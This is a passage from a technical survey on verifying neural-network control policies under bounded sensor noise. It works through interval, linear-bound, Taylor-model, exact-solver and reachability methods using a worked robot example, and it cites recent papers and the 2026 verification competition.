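With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest score. The only assumption about the runs is exchangeability, which means that their order carries no information. A new run is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 runs. It has a 95% probability of ranking 95th or lower, in which case its largest error is within the bound. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the method treats each run as one sample.

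Calibrating each step separately requires much more data. To keep the total failure rate over 200 steps at 5%, each step may fail with a probability of only 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The method then needs at least 3,999 recorded runs to give a finite bound, compared with 19 when it scores whole runs. (With 19, the bound is the largest error seen in those runs.) *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a per-observation guarantee for an aircraft-taxiing system. For each observation, the network's set of estimates contains the true state with a chosen probability, so a statement about a whole run has to account for all of its observations.

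The guarantee has practical limits even with scoring by run. Calibration requires the true states, for example from a motion-capture system or a simulator. The new run must come from the same process as the recorded ones, with the same controller, because a retrained policy reaches different states and encounters different errors. The 95% target is also an average across runs. If one run in ten takes place at dusk, the bound could hold in 99% of daytime runs and only 60% of dusk runs and still meet the target. Very low failure rates also require many recorded runs, at least 99,999 for a failure rate of one run in 100,000.

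*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that combines conformal prediction with bounds that depend on the state. The method divides the state space into regions and scores each run by its largest error within each region. It also divides the permitted failure rate, α, among the regions. A search algorithm chooses the regions' borders and their shares of α.

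They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the computed sets of reachable states were 21% smaller in total than with the best bounds that varied only with time, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. With two regions, the sets were much larger than with the time-based bounds. For the model racing car, the best sets were only 0.5% smaller, although the proven clearance from the walls rose from 20 to 21 centimetres.

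The target in both tests was that 95% of runs stay within the bounds. On 2,000 fresh runs of each system, the measured share was between 94.7% and 96.1% for Mountain Car and between 96.6% and 97.7% for the racing car. These results depend on the calibration runs having the same blur as the test runs. If the lens became dirty after calibration, this assumption would no longer hold, and the calculation would not reveal it.

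### Missing errors and impossible readings

An interval around the true value suits jitter, rounding and small calibration errors, but is much less suitable when a reading no longer tracks the true value. A range sensor that gets no echo may report its maximum distance, or the software may repeat the last valid reading. A laser beam that bounces off a glossy surface can measure the distance to something else, and a parked van can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the car. Lin and colleagues mention a tunnel that blocks GPS reception. An attacker who broadcasts false GPS signals can choose the error.

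In principle the bound can cover all of this. Lin and colleagues point out that it can always be made large enough to contain every error in service, though the result is then more conservative. If the sensor fails when the robot is 0.7 metres from the wall and reports 10 metres, the robot moves a full metre and hits the wall. Covering that failure takes an ε of 9.3 metres, and no policy that relies on the sensor could pass a check with such a large bound. Engineers therefore usually leave these faults out of ε and need some other protection against them.

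The bound also allows readings that a real sensor would almost never produce. Suppose 20 laser beams hit a flat wall and each reading may be off by up to 10 centimetres. The bound then allows a zigzag in which every second reading is 10 centimetres too long and the others are 10 centimetres too short. A miscalibrated scanner would shift all the readings together, and independent noise would almost never produce this pattern. If the network fails only on the zigzag, the verifier correctly reports a counterexample, and the policy fails the check because of an observation it will almost certainly never receive.

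The zigzag comes from the input set rather than from over-approximation, so even a complete verifier would find it. Removing it requires a better description of the possible observations. Including impossible readings in the set leads to rejecting policies that may be fine, whereas omitting possible errors from it leads to proofs that don't hold on the road.

### Which images are possible?

Both mistakes are most serious with cameras. A separate interval for each pixel can cover faint speckle, but a shadow can darken half the image at once. Intervals wide enough to cover the shadow also allow images in which the centreline is missing or a second one appears. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) noted that there was no established way to describe mathematically the range of real images a system might encounter.

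One solution is to ignore the pixels and bound the error in the estimated position, as Lin and colleagues did in their taxiing study. Another is to train a second network to draw the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues did this for a taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They collected 10,000 simulated photographs from a 200-metre stretch of one runway and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They then trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to draw images that a discriminator mistakes for the collected ones, while the discriminator learns to tell them apart.

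The generator's four inputs were the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two latent variables for everything else that changes the picture, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Katz and colleagues connected its output to the controller's input, so the combined network had four inputs instead of 128, few enough for existing verification tools. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the range of possible steering commands in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of states the aircraft could reach shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre. The analysis was inconclusive for some starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

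Katz and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. To see how much it might miss, they calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. This exposed one bad generator, which had learned to draw only the gaps between the dashes. For the better one, the largest mismatch was a slightly shifted edge line. But the training images all came from the same stretch of runway, so the comparison doesn't test coverage of rain, night or another airport. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often drew flawed images near the limits. This made the set of images more realistic, but it also made the proof's coverage depend partly on human judgement.

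*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) made the method more precise by analysing the generator, controller and aircraft motion together, several steps at a time, instead of computing the steering range first and the motion afterwards. In the taxiing example, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than the new method's. In an emergency-braking example with 24 times as many pixels, the older method couldn't prove any state safe, while the new one made an analysis possible. The paper adds that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

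Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, attribute much of the remaining imprecision to the latent variables. These variables have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what limits to set on them, and wide limits allow images that the camera never takes. Their generator has no latent variables and produces exactly one image for each state. They trained it to be most accurate on the pixels that affect the controller's action, which they found by covering patches of the image and recording how much the action changed. In four simulated tasks, the computed range for the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the older kind of generator.

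Part of that gain comes from leaving out variation in the images. Katz and colleagues included latent variables so that the image could vary while the aircraft stayed in the same state. A model with one image per state can't represent a skid mark or a change of light unless someone adds it to the state. The narrower result is better for the conditions it covers, but it covers fewer of them, so it suits a camera in constant light better than one on a public road.

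*Abstract Rendering* (2025) replaces the trained generator with a three-dimensional model of the scene built from small coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions. These limits follow from the geometry of the scene, so no one has to guess the range of a latent variable. They apply only to the scene as modelled and don't account for an object left on the runway afterwards.

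## How can every action a network might take under noise be computed?

A one-step check has to cover the network's response to every reading within the noise bound. These responses form the action reachable set. Verifiers compute limits that no action in this set can exceed. Their methods differ in how close these limits are to the true ones and how much computation they need.

Suppose that the robot is 2.4 metres from the wall and ε is 0.2 metres, so its observed distance y lies between 2.2 and 2.6. Its speed is

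u = 0.5·ReLU(y − 0.5) − 0.5·ReLU(y − 2.5).

The speed rises from 0.85 at y = 2.2 to 1.00 at y = 2.5 and then stays there, so the true range is 0.85 to 1.00 metres per step. The robot would need a speed above 2.0 to cross the collision line in one step, and even very rough bounds rule that out. For a harder test, suppose the robot must also keep to a speed limit of 1.02. The policy does not exceed this limit, but not every method can prove that.

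### Interval propagation

The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, one layer at a time. Where a weight is negative, the two ends swap roles, because subtracting a large number gives a small result. For the robot, the calculation is:

- observed distance: 2.2 to 2.6
- first neuron: 1.7 to 2.1
- second neuron: −0.3 to 0.1 before the ReLU, 0 to 0.1 after it
- lowest speed: 0.5·1.7 − 0.5·0.1 = 0.80
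- highest speed: 0.5·2.1 − 0.5·0 = 1.05

The result, 0.80 to 1.05, contains the true range but extends 0.05 beyond it at both ends. A speed of 1.05 would require the first neuron to output 2.1, which requires an observed distance of 2.6, and the second to output 0, which requires a distance of 2.5 or less. Both neurons read the same observation, so this can't happen. A speed of 0.80 is impossible for the same reason, since it combines a reading of 2.2 in one neuron with a reading of 2.6 in the other.

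*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the large errors of plain interval analysis to these ignored dependencies. For example, y − y is always zero, but if y lies between 2.2 and 2.6, interval arithmetic gives −0.4 to 0.4. Something similar happens in the robot's policy when both neurons are active. At a true distance of 2.8 metres with the same noise, the robot's speed is 1.00 for every possible reading, but interval propagation gives 0.80 to 1.20.

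Interval propagation is still useful because it takes little more computation than running the network twice. It is enough when the unsafe actions are far away, as the collision speed of 2.0 is here. More precise methods also use it for their first estimate of each neuron's range.

### Linear bounds

The lost information is the formula that connects each neuron to the observation. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a method that keeps a simplified version of this formula. It works in three steps:

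1. Find a lowest value l and a highest value h for the input of every activation function, for example by interval propagation.
2. Replace each activation function with two straight lines, one that stays on or below it between l and h and one that stays on or above it.
3. Start from the output and substitute these lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the observation remains.

The result is a pair of linear limits on the policy π:

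A₁y + b₁ ≤ π(y) ≤ A₂y + b₂

In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) turn these limits into an interval of actions. To find the highest action, they use each input's maximum where its coefficient is positive and its minimum where the coefficient is negative. They do the reverse for the lowest action. They also point out that interval propagation is the special case of CROWN in which all the lines are flat.

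CROWN represents the robot's first neuron exactly, because its input never changes sign and the ReLU is therefore a straight line over the input's range. The second neuron's input, v = y − 2.5, runs from −0.3 to 0.1 and so crosses the ReLU's bend at zero. CROWN bounds this ReLU between two lines. The upper line, 0.25(v + 0.3), joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. The lower line can be any line αv with α between 0 and 1.

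Because the policy subtracts the second neuron, its upper line gives the lower limit on speed:

u ≥ 0.5(y − 0.5) − 0.125(y − 2.2) = 0.375y + 0.025

At y = 2.2 this is 0.85, the exact minimum. The lower line gives the upper limit:

u ≤ 0.5(y − 0.5) − 0.5α(y − 2.5)

This is largest at y = 2.6, where it equals 1.05 − 0.05α. CROWN usually sets the slope for each neuron to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller gap between the line and the ReLU. Here it sets α to 0, so the upper limit is 1.05 and the proof fails.

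*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool α,β-CROWN improves on this. The tool adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the final limit. For the robot, the best slope is 1, which gives an upper limit of exactly 1.00 and proves that the robot keeps to the speed limit. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound limit, so the tool can stop adjusting at any point without risking a false proof.

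### Taylor models

A Taylor model replaces the two lines with a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial in the sensor errors that approximates a neuron's value, and I, the remainder, is an interval that contains the difference between that value and p. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a verifier based on this idea, and He and colleagues later used that verifier to check their navigation policies.

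For the robot, the observation is y = 2.4 + 0.2z, where z, the scaled sensor error, lies between −1 and 1. POLAR then repeats two steps for each layer of the network.

The layer step applies the weights and biases. POLAR multiplies and adds the polynomials exactly and treats the remainders as intervals. The inputs to the robot's two neurons become 1.9 + 0.2z and −0.1 + 0.2z, both still with a remainder of zero. Both contain the same z, which preserves their dependence on the same reading.

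The activation step passes these polynomials through the activation function. POLAR finds the range of the neuron's input, fits a polynomial to the activation function over that range, and computes a remainder that covers the fitting error. It then substitutes the neuron's own polynomial into the fitted one and moves terms above a chosen degree into the remainder.

The standard way to fit a polynomial is a Taylor expansion, which requires a smooth function and therefore fails at the bend of a ReLU. Bernstein polynomials only require a continuous one. A Bernstein polynomial of order k takes the values of the function σ at k + 1 evenly spaced points from l to h and blends them:

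p(v) = Σ σ(l + (h − l)s/k) · C(k, s) · tˢ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ˢ

Here s runs from 0 to k, C(k, s) is the binomial coefficient, and t = (v − l)/(h − l) measures how far v lies along the range.

For a ReLU, this polynomial p never lies below the function, and the gap is largest at the bend, where it equals p(0). POLAR therefore lowers the polynomial by p(0)/2 and uses ±p(0)/2 as the remainder.

At order 1, the Bernstein polynomial for the robot's second neuron is the same line as CROWN's upper line, 0.25(v + 0.3), and p(0) is 0.075. The speed becomes

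u = 0.944 + 0.075z ± 0.019

which gives a range of 0.85 to 1.038, too wide to prove the speed limit. At order 4, the gap at the bend shrinks to 0.032 and the highest speed to 1.016, which is enough.

CROWN with the best slope did better than either, so a Taylor model isn't always more precise. The Taylor model's error band has the same width everywhere, even though the Bernstein polynomial fits the ReLU exactly at both ends of the range. Polynomials have a greater advantage for curved activation functions such as tanh, which a straight line fits poorly. They also help when checking whole runs, because they can record how each action depends on the robot's starting state.

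For curved functions, POLAR has no equally simple formula for the gap, so it measures the gap at m evenly spaced points, takes the largest value, and adds L(h − l)/m, where L is the steepest slope of the function. The added term allows for the gap being larger somewhere between those points.

POLAR also computes a Taylor expansion wherever the function is smooth and keeps whichever polynomial leaves the smaller remainder after substitution. A smaller remainder before substitution does not guarantee a smaller one afterwards, as Huang and colleagues show with two approximations of a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function. One approximation started with a remainder just over half as wide as the other's, but after substitution its remainder was nearly twice as wide.

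The remainders can lose precision in the same way as plain intervals. Suppose the same error, between −0.1 and 0.1, enters two neurons, and the next layer subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. The error cancels, but interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2. POLAR avoids much of this loss by storing each remainder together with the weights applied to it since, and converting it to an interval only when necessary. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

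Huang and colleagues measured the benefit on a simulated quadrotor over 50 control steps. With degree-3 polynomials and a medium-sized set of starting states, storing the remainders this way made the final error band about eight times narrower. For the largest starting set, POLAR finished only when it used both techniques and degree-4 polynomials. It used Bernstein polynomials for just 3% of the neurons, so a few badly approximated neurons can evidently ruin an otherwise precise calculation.

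### Exact solvers

An exact method encodes the network's equations in full, without approximating the ReLU. A general-purpose solver then searches the range of possible observations for one that leads to an unsafe action. Given enough time, the solver either finds one or proves that none exists, so this method is complete.

A mixed-integer solver handles equations in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU with output r and input v by a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

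- r ≥ 0 and r ≥ v
- r ≤ hδ
- r ≤ v − l(1 − δ)

These conditions force r to be 0 when δ = 0 and to equal v when δ = 1. The robot's first neuron is always active, so only the second needs a switch. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions describe the triangle between the ReLU and the upper line from CROWN. Tighter values of l and h shrink this triangle and shorten the search, which is why α,β-CROWN computes its own bounds before it calls a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks.

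SMT solvers (satisfiability modulo theories) combine logical choices with arithmetic. To test whether the robot can exceed 1.02, such a solver can try each state of the second neuron:

- Inactive: y is at most 2.5, so the speed is at most 1.00.
- Active: the speed is exactly 1.00.

Neither case allows a speed above 1.02, so the policy passes. If the limit were 0.95, the inactive case would allow any reading above 2.4 and up to 2.5, and the solver could return 2.45, which gives a speed of 0.975.

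NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, also records why a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible, then skips every later case that contains the same conflict. In the wall example, the second neuron can never be active while the first is inactive, because the reading would have to be both above 2.5 and below 0.5.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines quick limits with the case distinctions of an exact solver. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) describes a version called ReluVal, which works as follows:

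1. Compute limits on the output for the whole range of inputs.
2. If the limits exclude every unsafe output, report that the policy is safe there.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a few inputs from the range. If one gives an unsafe output, report it as a counterexample.
4. If none does, split the range and repeat the process for each part, up to a preset number of rounds.

A proof needs every part to pass.

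For the robot, the natural place to split is an observed distance of 2.5 metres, where the second neuron switches on. Between 2.2 and 2.5, only the first neuron contributes and the speed is 0.5(y − 0.5), which ranges from 0.85 to 1.00. Between 2.5 and 2.6, both are active and the speed is

0.5(y − 0.5) − 0.5(y − 2.5) = 1.00.

Together, the two parts give the exact range.

The split lowers the maximum only because the calculation keeps the linear expressions, in which y cancels. With plain intervals, the upper part gives 0.95 to 1.05, so the same split would not lower the overall maximum. Splitting further would, because the excess shrinks with the width of each part. Dividing the interval between 2.5 and 2.6 into three equal parts lowers the maximum to 1.017, which is just low enough to prove that the speed limit holds.

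With many inputs, splitting their ranges takes a lot of computation. Halving the range of each of 25 sensor readings once produces more than 33 million boxes. A verifier can instead split on whether a particular neuron is active. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits the inputs on small problems and the neurons on larger ReLU networks.

Splitting on a neuron adds a condition that the limits should take into account. In α,β-CROWN, an adjustable number β does this. Suppose that the tool considers the case in which the robot's second neuron is inactive, so y ≤ 2.5, but still computes its limit over the full range up to 2.6. The expression 0.5(y − 0.5) would then reach 1.05. Since 2.5 − y can't be negative in this case, adding β(2.5 − y) gives another valid upper limit:

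u ≤ 0.5(y − 0.5) + β(2.5 − y)

With β = 0.5, y cancels and the limit is 1.00. In a deep network, a neuron's state restricts the inputs in a complicated way, and this method uses the restriction without working out the shape of the remaining input region.

### From a set of actions to a verdict

If an over-approximation R of the policy's actions doesn't overlap the set Y of unsafe actions, the policy is safe. If R lies entirely inside Y, the policy is unsafe, because R contains every action it can take. If R only partly overlaps Y, the policy could be safe or unsafe.

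The interval result for the robot's speed is 0.80 to 1.05. This range includes unsafe speeds whether the limit is 1.02, which the policy keeps to, or 0.95, which it breaks.

| Method | Range of speeds | Speed limit 1.02 | Speed limit 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.80 to 1.05 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | 0.85 to 1.05 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Taylor model, order 1 | 0.85 to 1.038 | Undecided | Undecided |
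| Taylor model, order 4 | 0.85 to 1.016 | Safe | Undecided |
| Linear bounds, best slope | 0.85 to 1.00 | Safe | Undecided |
| Exact solver, or split at 2.5 | 0.85 to 1.00 | Safe | Unsafe |

Linear bounds with the best slope give the exact range, but we can't tell from the calculation that the range is exact, so we still don't know whether the network can violate the lower limit. Running the network once on a reading of 2.6 would show that it can, since the resulting speed of 1.00 is a counterexample.

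SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimisation instead of computing an over-approximation, so the true range may extend further. It reports a case as safe when the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound.

When a policy picks the highest-scoring of a few fixed actions, a verifier checks whether noise could make an unsafe action score highest. Suppose "forward" is unsafe and its score ranges from 1.0 to 1.4, while the score for "left" ranges from 1.2 to 1.6. The ranges overlap, so they aren't enough to rule out "forward". But if the same sensor error moves both scores together, "left" may always be 0.2 ahead. A verifier should therefore bound the difference between the scores, and linear bounds are well suited to this.

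A policy with several continuous commands raises a similar problem. The policies that He and colleagues checked output a forward speed and a turning rate. POLAR gives a polynomial for each, but the verdict uses only the lowest and highest value of each command. Together, these two ranges form a rectangle of possible commands. If a policy always slows down before a sharp turn, the rectangle still includes a sharp turn at full speed, so the check can report a danger that doesn't exist.

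He and colleagues then take the lowest, middle and highest value of each command and simulate the robot's motion over one control interval for each of the nine combinations. They count the state as safe if none of the nine brings the robot too close to an obstacle. They acknowledge that only the limits on the commands are formally guaranteed, so an untested combination could still cause a collision. This is unlikely when the rectangle is small, and for their method the ranges averaged only 0.019 metres per second in speed and 0.087 radians per second in turning rate. A proof of safety would require limits on the robot's motion for every combination in the rectangle.

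### Which tools are fastest, and for what?

Marzari and colleagues timed one-step tools on policies for avoiding aircraft collisions, steering one aircraft to join another (Dubin's rejoin), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The policies were fully connected ReLU networks that chose between fixed actions, and the tools checked them under bounded sensor noise. Many tools took similar amounts of time on a standard set of aircraft-collision cases. On the other control tasks, tools based on linear bounds were consistently faster than exact solvers as the number of cases grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled particularly well.

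These results favour linear bounds for checking the same policy at thousands of states. The comparison left out policies with continuous commands, so the results are less informative about them. POLAR took 2.5 seconds per state with ten parallel threads, according to He and colleagues, or nearly four minutes for a typical run of about 90 states. That is practical for an assessment after training but far too slow for a robot that has to check each action before it moves.

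The 2026 competition had similar results. α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools, followed by Vibecheck, whose developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Both tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound and can also call a mixed-integer solver. The ranking depends on how many cases a tool solves within the time limit, not on its speed. Only a few of the benchmarks involve control. One of these has 186 checks on networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check, though when researchers first ran them, some took days and others never finished.

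Marzari and colleagues recommend over-approximation for proving safety and SMT-style solvers for finding counterexamples, but the competition tools show that one tool can try several methods in turn. NNV first simulates a fixed number of inputs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it tries a rough over-approximation, then a more precise one and finally an exact analysis. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for a counterexample by repeatedly moving the input in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. It then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if those fail. It never splits a problem, yet it finished ninth, ahead of four tools that were more elaborate. Searching first makes sense for an engineer with a new policy, because a quick search can expose a bad policy before anyone spends hours trying to prove it safe. However, one of the competition's benchmarks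 contains hidden counterexamples that such searches usually miss.

A counterexample is a single reading, and engineers who want to repair a policy may need to know all the readings that cause trouble. With a speed limit of 0.95, every reading above 2.4 makes the robot too fast, which is half of the noise range. Some tools map such regions. Marzari and colleagues report how much of the unsafe region three approximate methods covered, and how long they took:

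| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS) | 91% in 12.8 s | 90% in 0.65 s | 91% in 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 76% in 32 s | 76% in 2 s | 77% in 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75% in 85 s | 77% in 12 s | 76% in 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | 79% in 656 s | 85% in 260 s | 90% in 66 s |

An exact method mapped the entire region for the aircraft task but took 1 hour and 46 minutes. PREMAP had no approximation error on any task, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe had errors of up to 0.5%. Marzari's research group developed ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, and the figures come from one of its earlier papers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. None of the three maps can prove a policy safe, since each leaves out between 9% and 25% of the unsafe readings. They are more useful for deciding where a policy needs further training.

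## How is a whole trajectory checked when every observation is noisy?

The methods in the last section limit what a policy can do with one noisy reading, but errors that are individually harmless can still add up to a collision over a whole run.

### Safe decisions that lead to a collision

Suppose that the robot at the wall has a noise bound of ε = 0.2 metres. At a true distance of x, its longest possible reading is x + 0.2. If that reading is between 0.5 and 2.5 metres, the highest possible speed is 0.5(x − 0.3), so the next distance is at least

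x − 0.5(x − 0.3) = 0.5x + 0.15.

This is at least 0.4 whenever x is at least 0.5, so every distance of at least 0.5 metres passes a one-step check. (Above 2.3 metres the robot moves at most 1 metre, which is also safe.) The noise-free run from 2 metres never comes closer than 0.5 metres, so all its states pass. The table compares that run with one in which every reading is 0.2 metres too long.

| Step | Distance without noise (m) | One-step check | Distance with error +0.2 (m) | One-step check |
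|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | Pass | 2.000 | Pass |
| 1 | 1.250 | Pass | 1.150 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.875 | Pass | 0.725 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.688 | Pass | 0.513 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.594 | Pass | 0.406 | Fail |
| 5 | 0.547 | Pass | 0.353 | Collision |

Every result in the table is correct. The noisy run collides because it reaches 0.406 metres, a distance that the noise-free run never visits.

Engineers could catch this by recording states from noisy runs and checking them. Random errors would probably be enough here, since the robot can't back away. But the engineers would find the problem only if one of the recorded states lies between 0.4 and 0.5 metres.

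### The largest error the robot tolerates

To cover every run, a proof needs a set of states that the robot cannot leave, whatever the errors are. Control engineers call this an invariant set. For the robot, the obvious candidate is every distance of 0.4 metres or more. Take any such distance x and any error e between −ε and ε. There are three cases:

- The reading x + e is 0.5 or less. The robot stands still.
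- The reading is between 0.5 and 2.5. The next distance is 0.5(x + 0.5 − e). Because x is greater than 0.5 − e, the next distance is also greater than 0.5 − e, and therefore greater than 0.5 − ε.
- The reading is above 2.5. The robot moves 1 metre from a distance greater than 2.5 − ε, so it stops beyond 1.5 − ε.

A moving robot therefore never gets closer to the wall than 0.5 − ε metres. If ε is 0.1 or less, that distance is at least 0.4 metres, and the robot stays safe for ever.

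Now suppose that ε is slightly greater than 0.1 and every error equals ε. From 2 metres, the distance after t steps is

0.5 − ε + (1.5 + ε)/2ᵗ,

which gets as close as we like to 0.5 − ε and so eventually falls below 0.4. Larger noise bounds allow the same errors. The robot is therefore safe for ever exactly when ε ≤ 0.1.

The collision may take some time. With ε = 0.101, the robot is still 0.4006 metres from the wall after ten steps and crosses the line on the eleventh. A ten-step check would correctly find no collision, but that result would be of little use for a robot that keeps running.

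### Following a set of positions

A network with hundreds of neurons doesn't allow such a short proof, so verifiers usually calculate where the machine could be after each step. This is forward reachability. One round of the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the set of states the machine could be in.
2. Add the noise bound to get the set of possible observations.
3. Use a network verifier to find limits on the actions.
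4. Use the equations of motion to find limits on the next state.
5. Stop if the new set overlaps the unsafe region. Otherwise, start again from the new set.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) describes how to check a whole trajectory under noisy observations with the tool α,β-CROWN. The result is sound regardless of how many steps it covers.

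It may not be precise, though. With ε = 0.05, the robot is safe because 0.05 is less than 0.1. The next table shows what happens when a verifier stores distance and speed as two separate intervals. The verifier finds the smallest next distance by subtracting the highest speed from the smallest current distance.

| Step | True range of distances (m) | Range from plain intervals (m) |
|---|---|---|
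| 1 | 1.225 to 1.275 | 1.225 to 1.275 |
| 2 | 0.838 to 0.913 | 0.813 to 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.644 to 0.731 | 0.569 to 0.806 |
| 4 | 0.547 to 0.641 | 0.391 to 0.797 |

At step four the lower limit is 0.391, which is past the collision line, so the verifier can't prove safety. This is a false alarm, because no robot can be at both of the distances used to calculate the limit. The calculation combines the smallest distance at step three, 0.569 metres, with the speed of a robot at 0.806 metres whose reading is also too long.

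The loss occurs when the verifier combines the speed with the distance. Jafarpour and colleagues warn that, for this reason, simply connecting a network verifier to a reachability tool can give overly conservative results. A better network verifier would not help, because the table already uses the exact range of speeds at every step.

If the current range of distances is w metres wide, the speeds cover a range of 0.5w + 0.05. Plain interval arithmetic adds this to w, so the new width is 1.5w + 0.05. In reality, a robot that is further away also drives faster, so the differences in distance shrink and the new width is 0.5w + 0.05. The true width never exceeds 0.1 metres, while the calculated width grows by more than half at every step.

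*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) compares these two calculations for general systems. One bounds the effect of the physics and the effect of the controller separately. The other combines the two effects before bounding them, so that opposite effects cancel. For the robot, the first gives 1 + 0.5 and the second gives 1 − 0.5.

With several variables, the bounds also lose precision when the motion rotates the set of possible states. Suppose the states form an upright square and one step turns it by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the original. If each of ten steps turns the latest box by 45 degrees and encloses it in a new upright box, the final box is 32 times as wide as the true set. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

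### Keeping track of each error

The false alarm disappears if the verifier records how the distance depends on the errors. Let z₀ be the first error divided by 0.05, so that it lies between −1 and 1, and let z₁ be the second, and so on. The robot's distance is then

- after one step: 1.25 − 0.025z₀
- after two steps: 0.875 − 0.0125z₀ − 0.025z₁
- after four steps: 0.594 − 0.003z₀ − 0.006z₁ − 0.013z₂ − 0.025z₃

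A set in this form, with a centre and a sum of terms that each vary between −1 and 1, is a zonotope. The smallest distance after four steps is 0.547 metres, the true minimum, and it occurs when all four errors are at their maximum. In the formula, the latest error has eight times the effect of the first, and all four push in the same direction, so a constant error is the worst possible sequence.

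The zonotope is exact so far because both neurons have been linear. The next reading can be as low as 0.497 metres, where the first neuron switches off. A zonotope can't represent the resulting bend exactly, so the verifier must add another term to cover the difference.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) uses the same symbols for the network and the physical system, which preserves the linear dependence between them. Its polynotopes extend this to polynomial dependence. The Taylor models from the last section can also carry a polynomial from one step to the next.

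Checking a whole trajectory takes a lot of computation and memory when every step adds noise. A policy with 25 noisy sensors receives 1,250 separate errors in 50 steps. A degree-two polynomial with one variable for each error can have more than 780,000 terms. A tool can save memory by merging old errors into one interval, but it then stops tracking the dependence on each of those errors, which made the method precise.

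Another option is to treat several steps as one large function of the starting state and all the errors. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls this one-shot reachability when it covers the whole period. For the robot's first four steps, this approach gives the exact range even with simple linear bounds. But the function contains a copy of the network for every step, so the number of neurons whose state is uncertain can grow very large.

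### Splitting the set

Plain intervals also work better on small sets. If a verifier splits the robot's range at step three into two halves and follows each half separately, the lower limit at step four rises from 0.391 to 0.45. This removes the false alarm at step four, but without another split it returns at step five, where the lower limit is 0.336.

The lower limit is too low by half the width of the piece, so narrower pieces reduce the error. The verifier can divide the distances from 0.4 to 2 metres into 32 pieces of 5 centimetres and check one step from each. With ε = 0.05, plain intervals show that no piece leads to a distance below 0.4 metres. Every next position also lies in one of the pieces, so the robot stays safe forever, and the verifier proves this without following any run beyond one step.

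Katz and colleagues divided an aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells in the same way. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each of six variables into 32 pieces gives about a billion cells.

Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on how fast the verifier can process each piece. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replaced a precise but slow optimisation with a faster, less precise one. They then used some of the time saved to split the set of starting states, which more than made up for the lost precision. Their method allows for errors in both the measurements and the motion. α,β-CROWN benefits from the same trade-off because a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

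More frequent control makes verification harder. A controller that acts ten times per second can correct its mistakes sooner than one that acts once per second, but the verifier needs ten times as many steps to cover the same period. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* reports that, for a taxiing aircraft, the region that existing methods can prove safe shrinks as the control frequency increases. It shrinks because approximation errors accumulate at every extra step, even though the real aircraft may well be safer.

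The paper approximates the network with a different linear formula in each region of states and bounds the difference between the formula and the network. A reachability tool can then treat the control as continuous. Each formula is valid only within its region, so the method checks that the aircraft stays inside it for the whole time step. If the aircraft might leave, the method enlarges the region and repeats the calculation.

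### Proofs without a time limit

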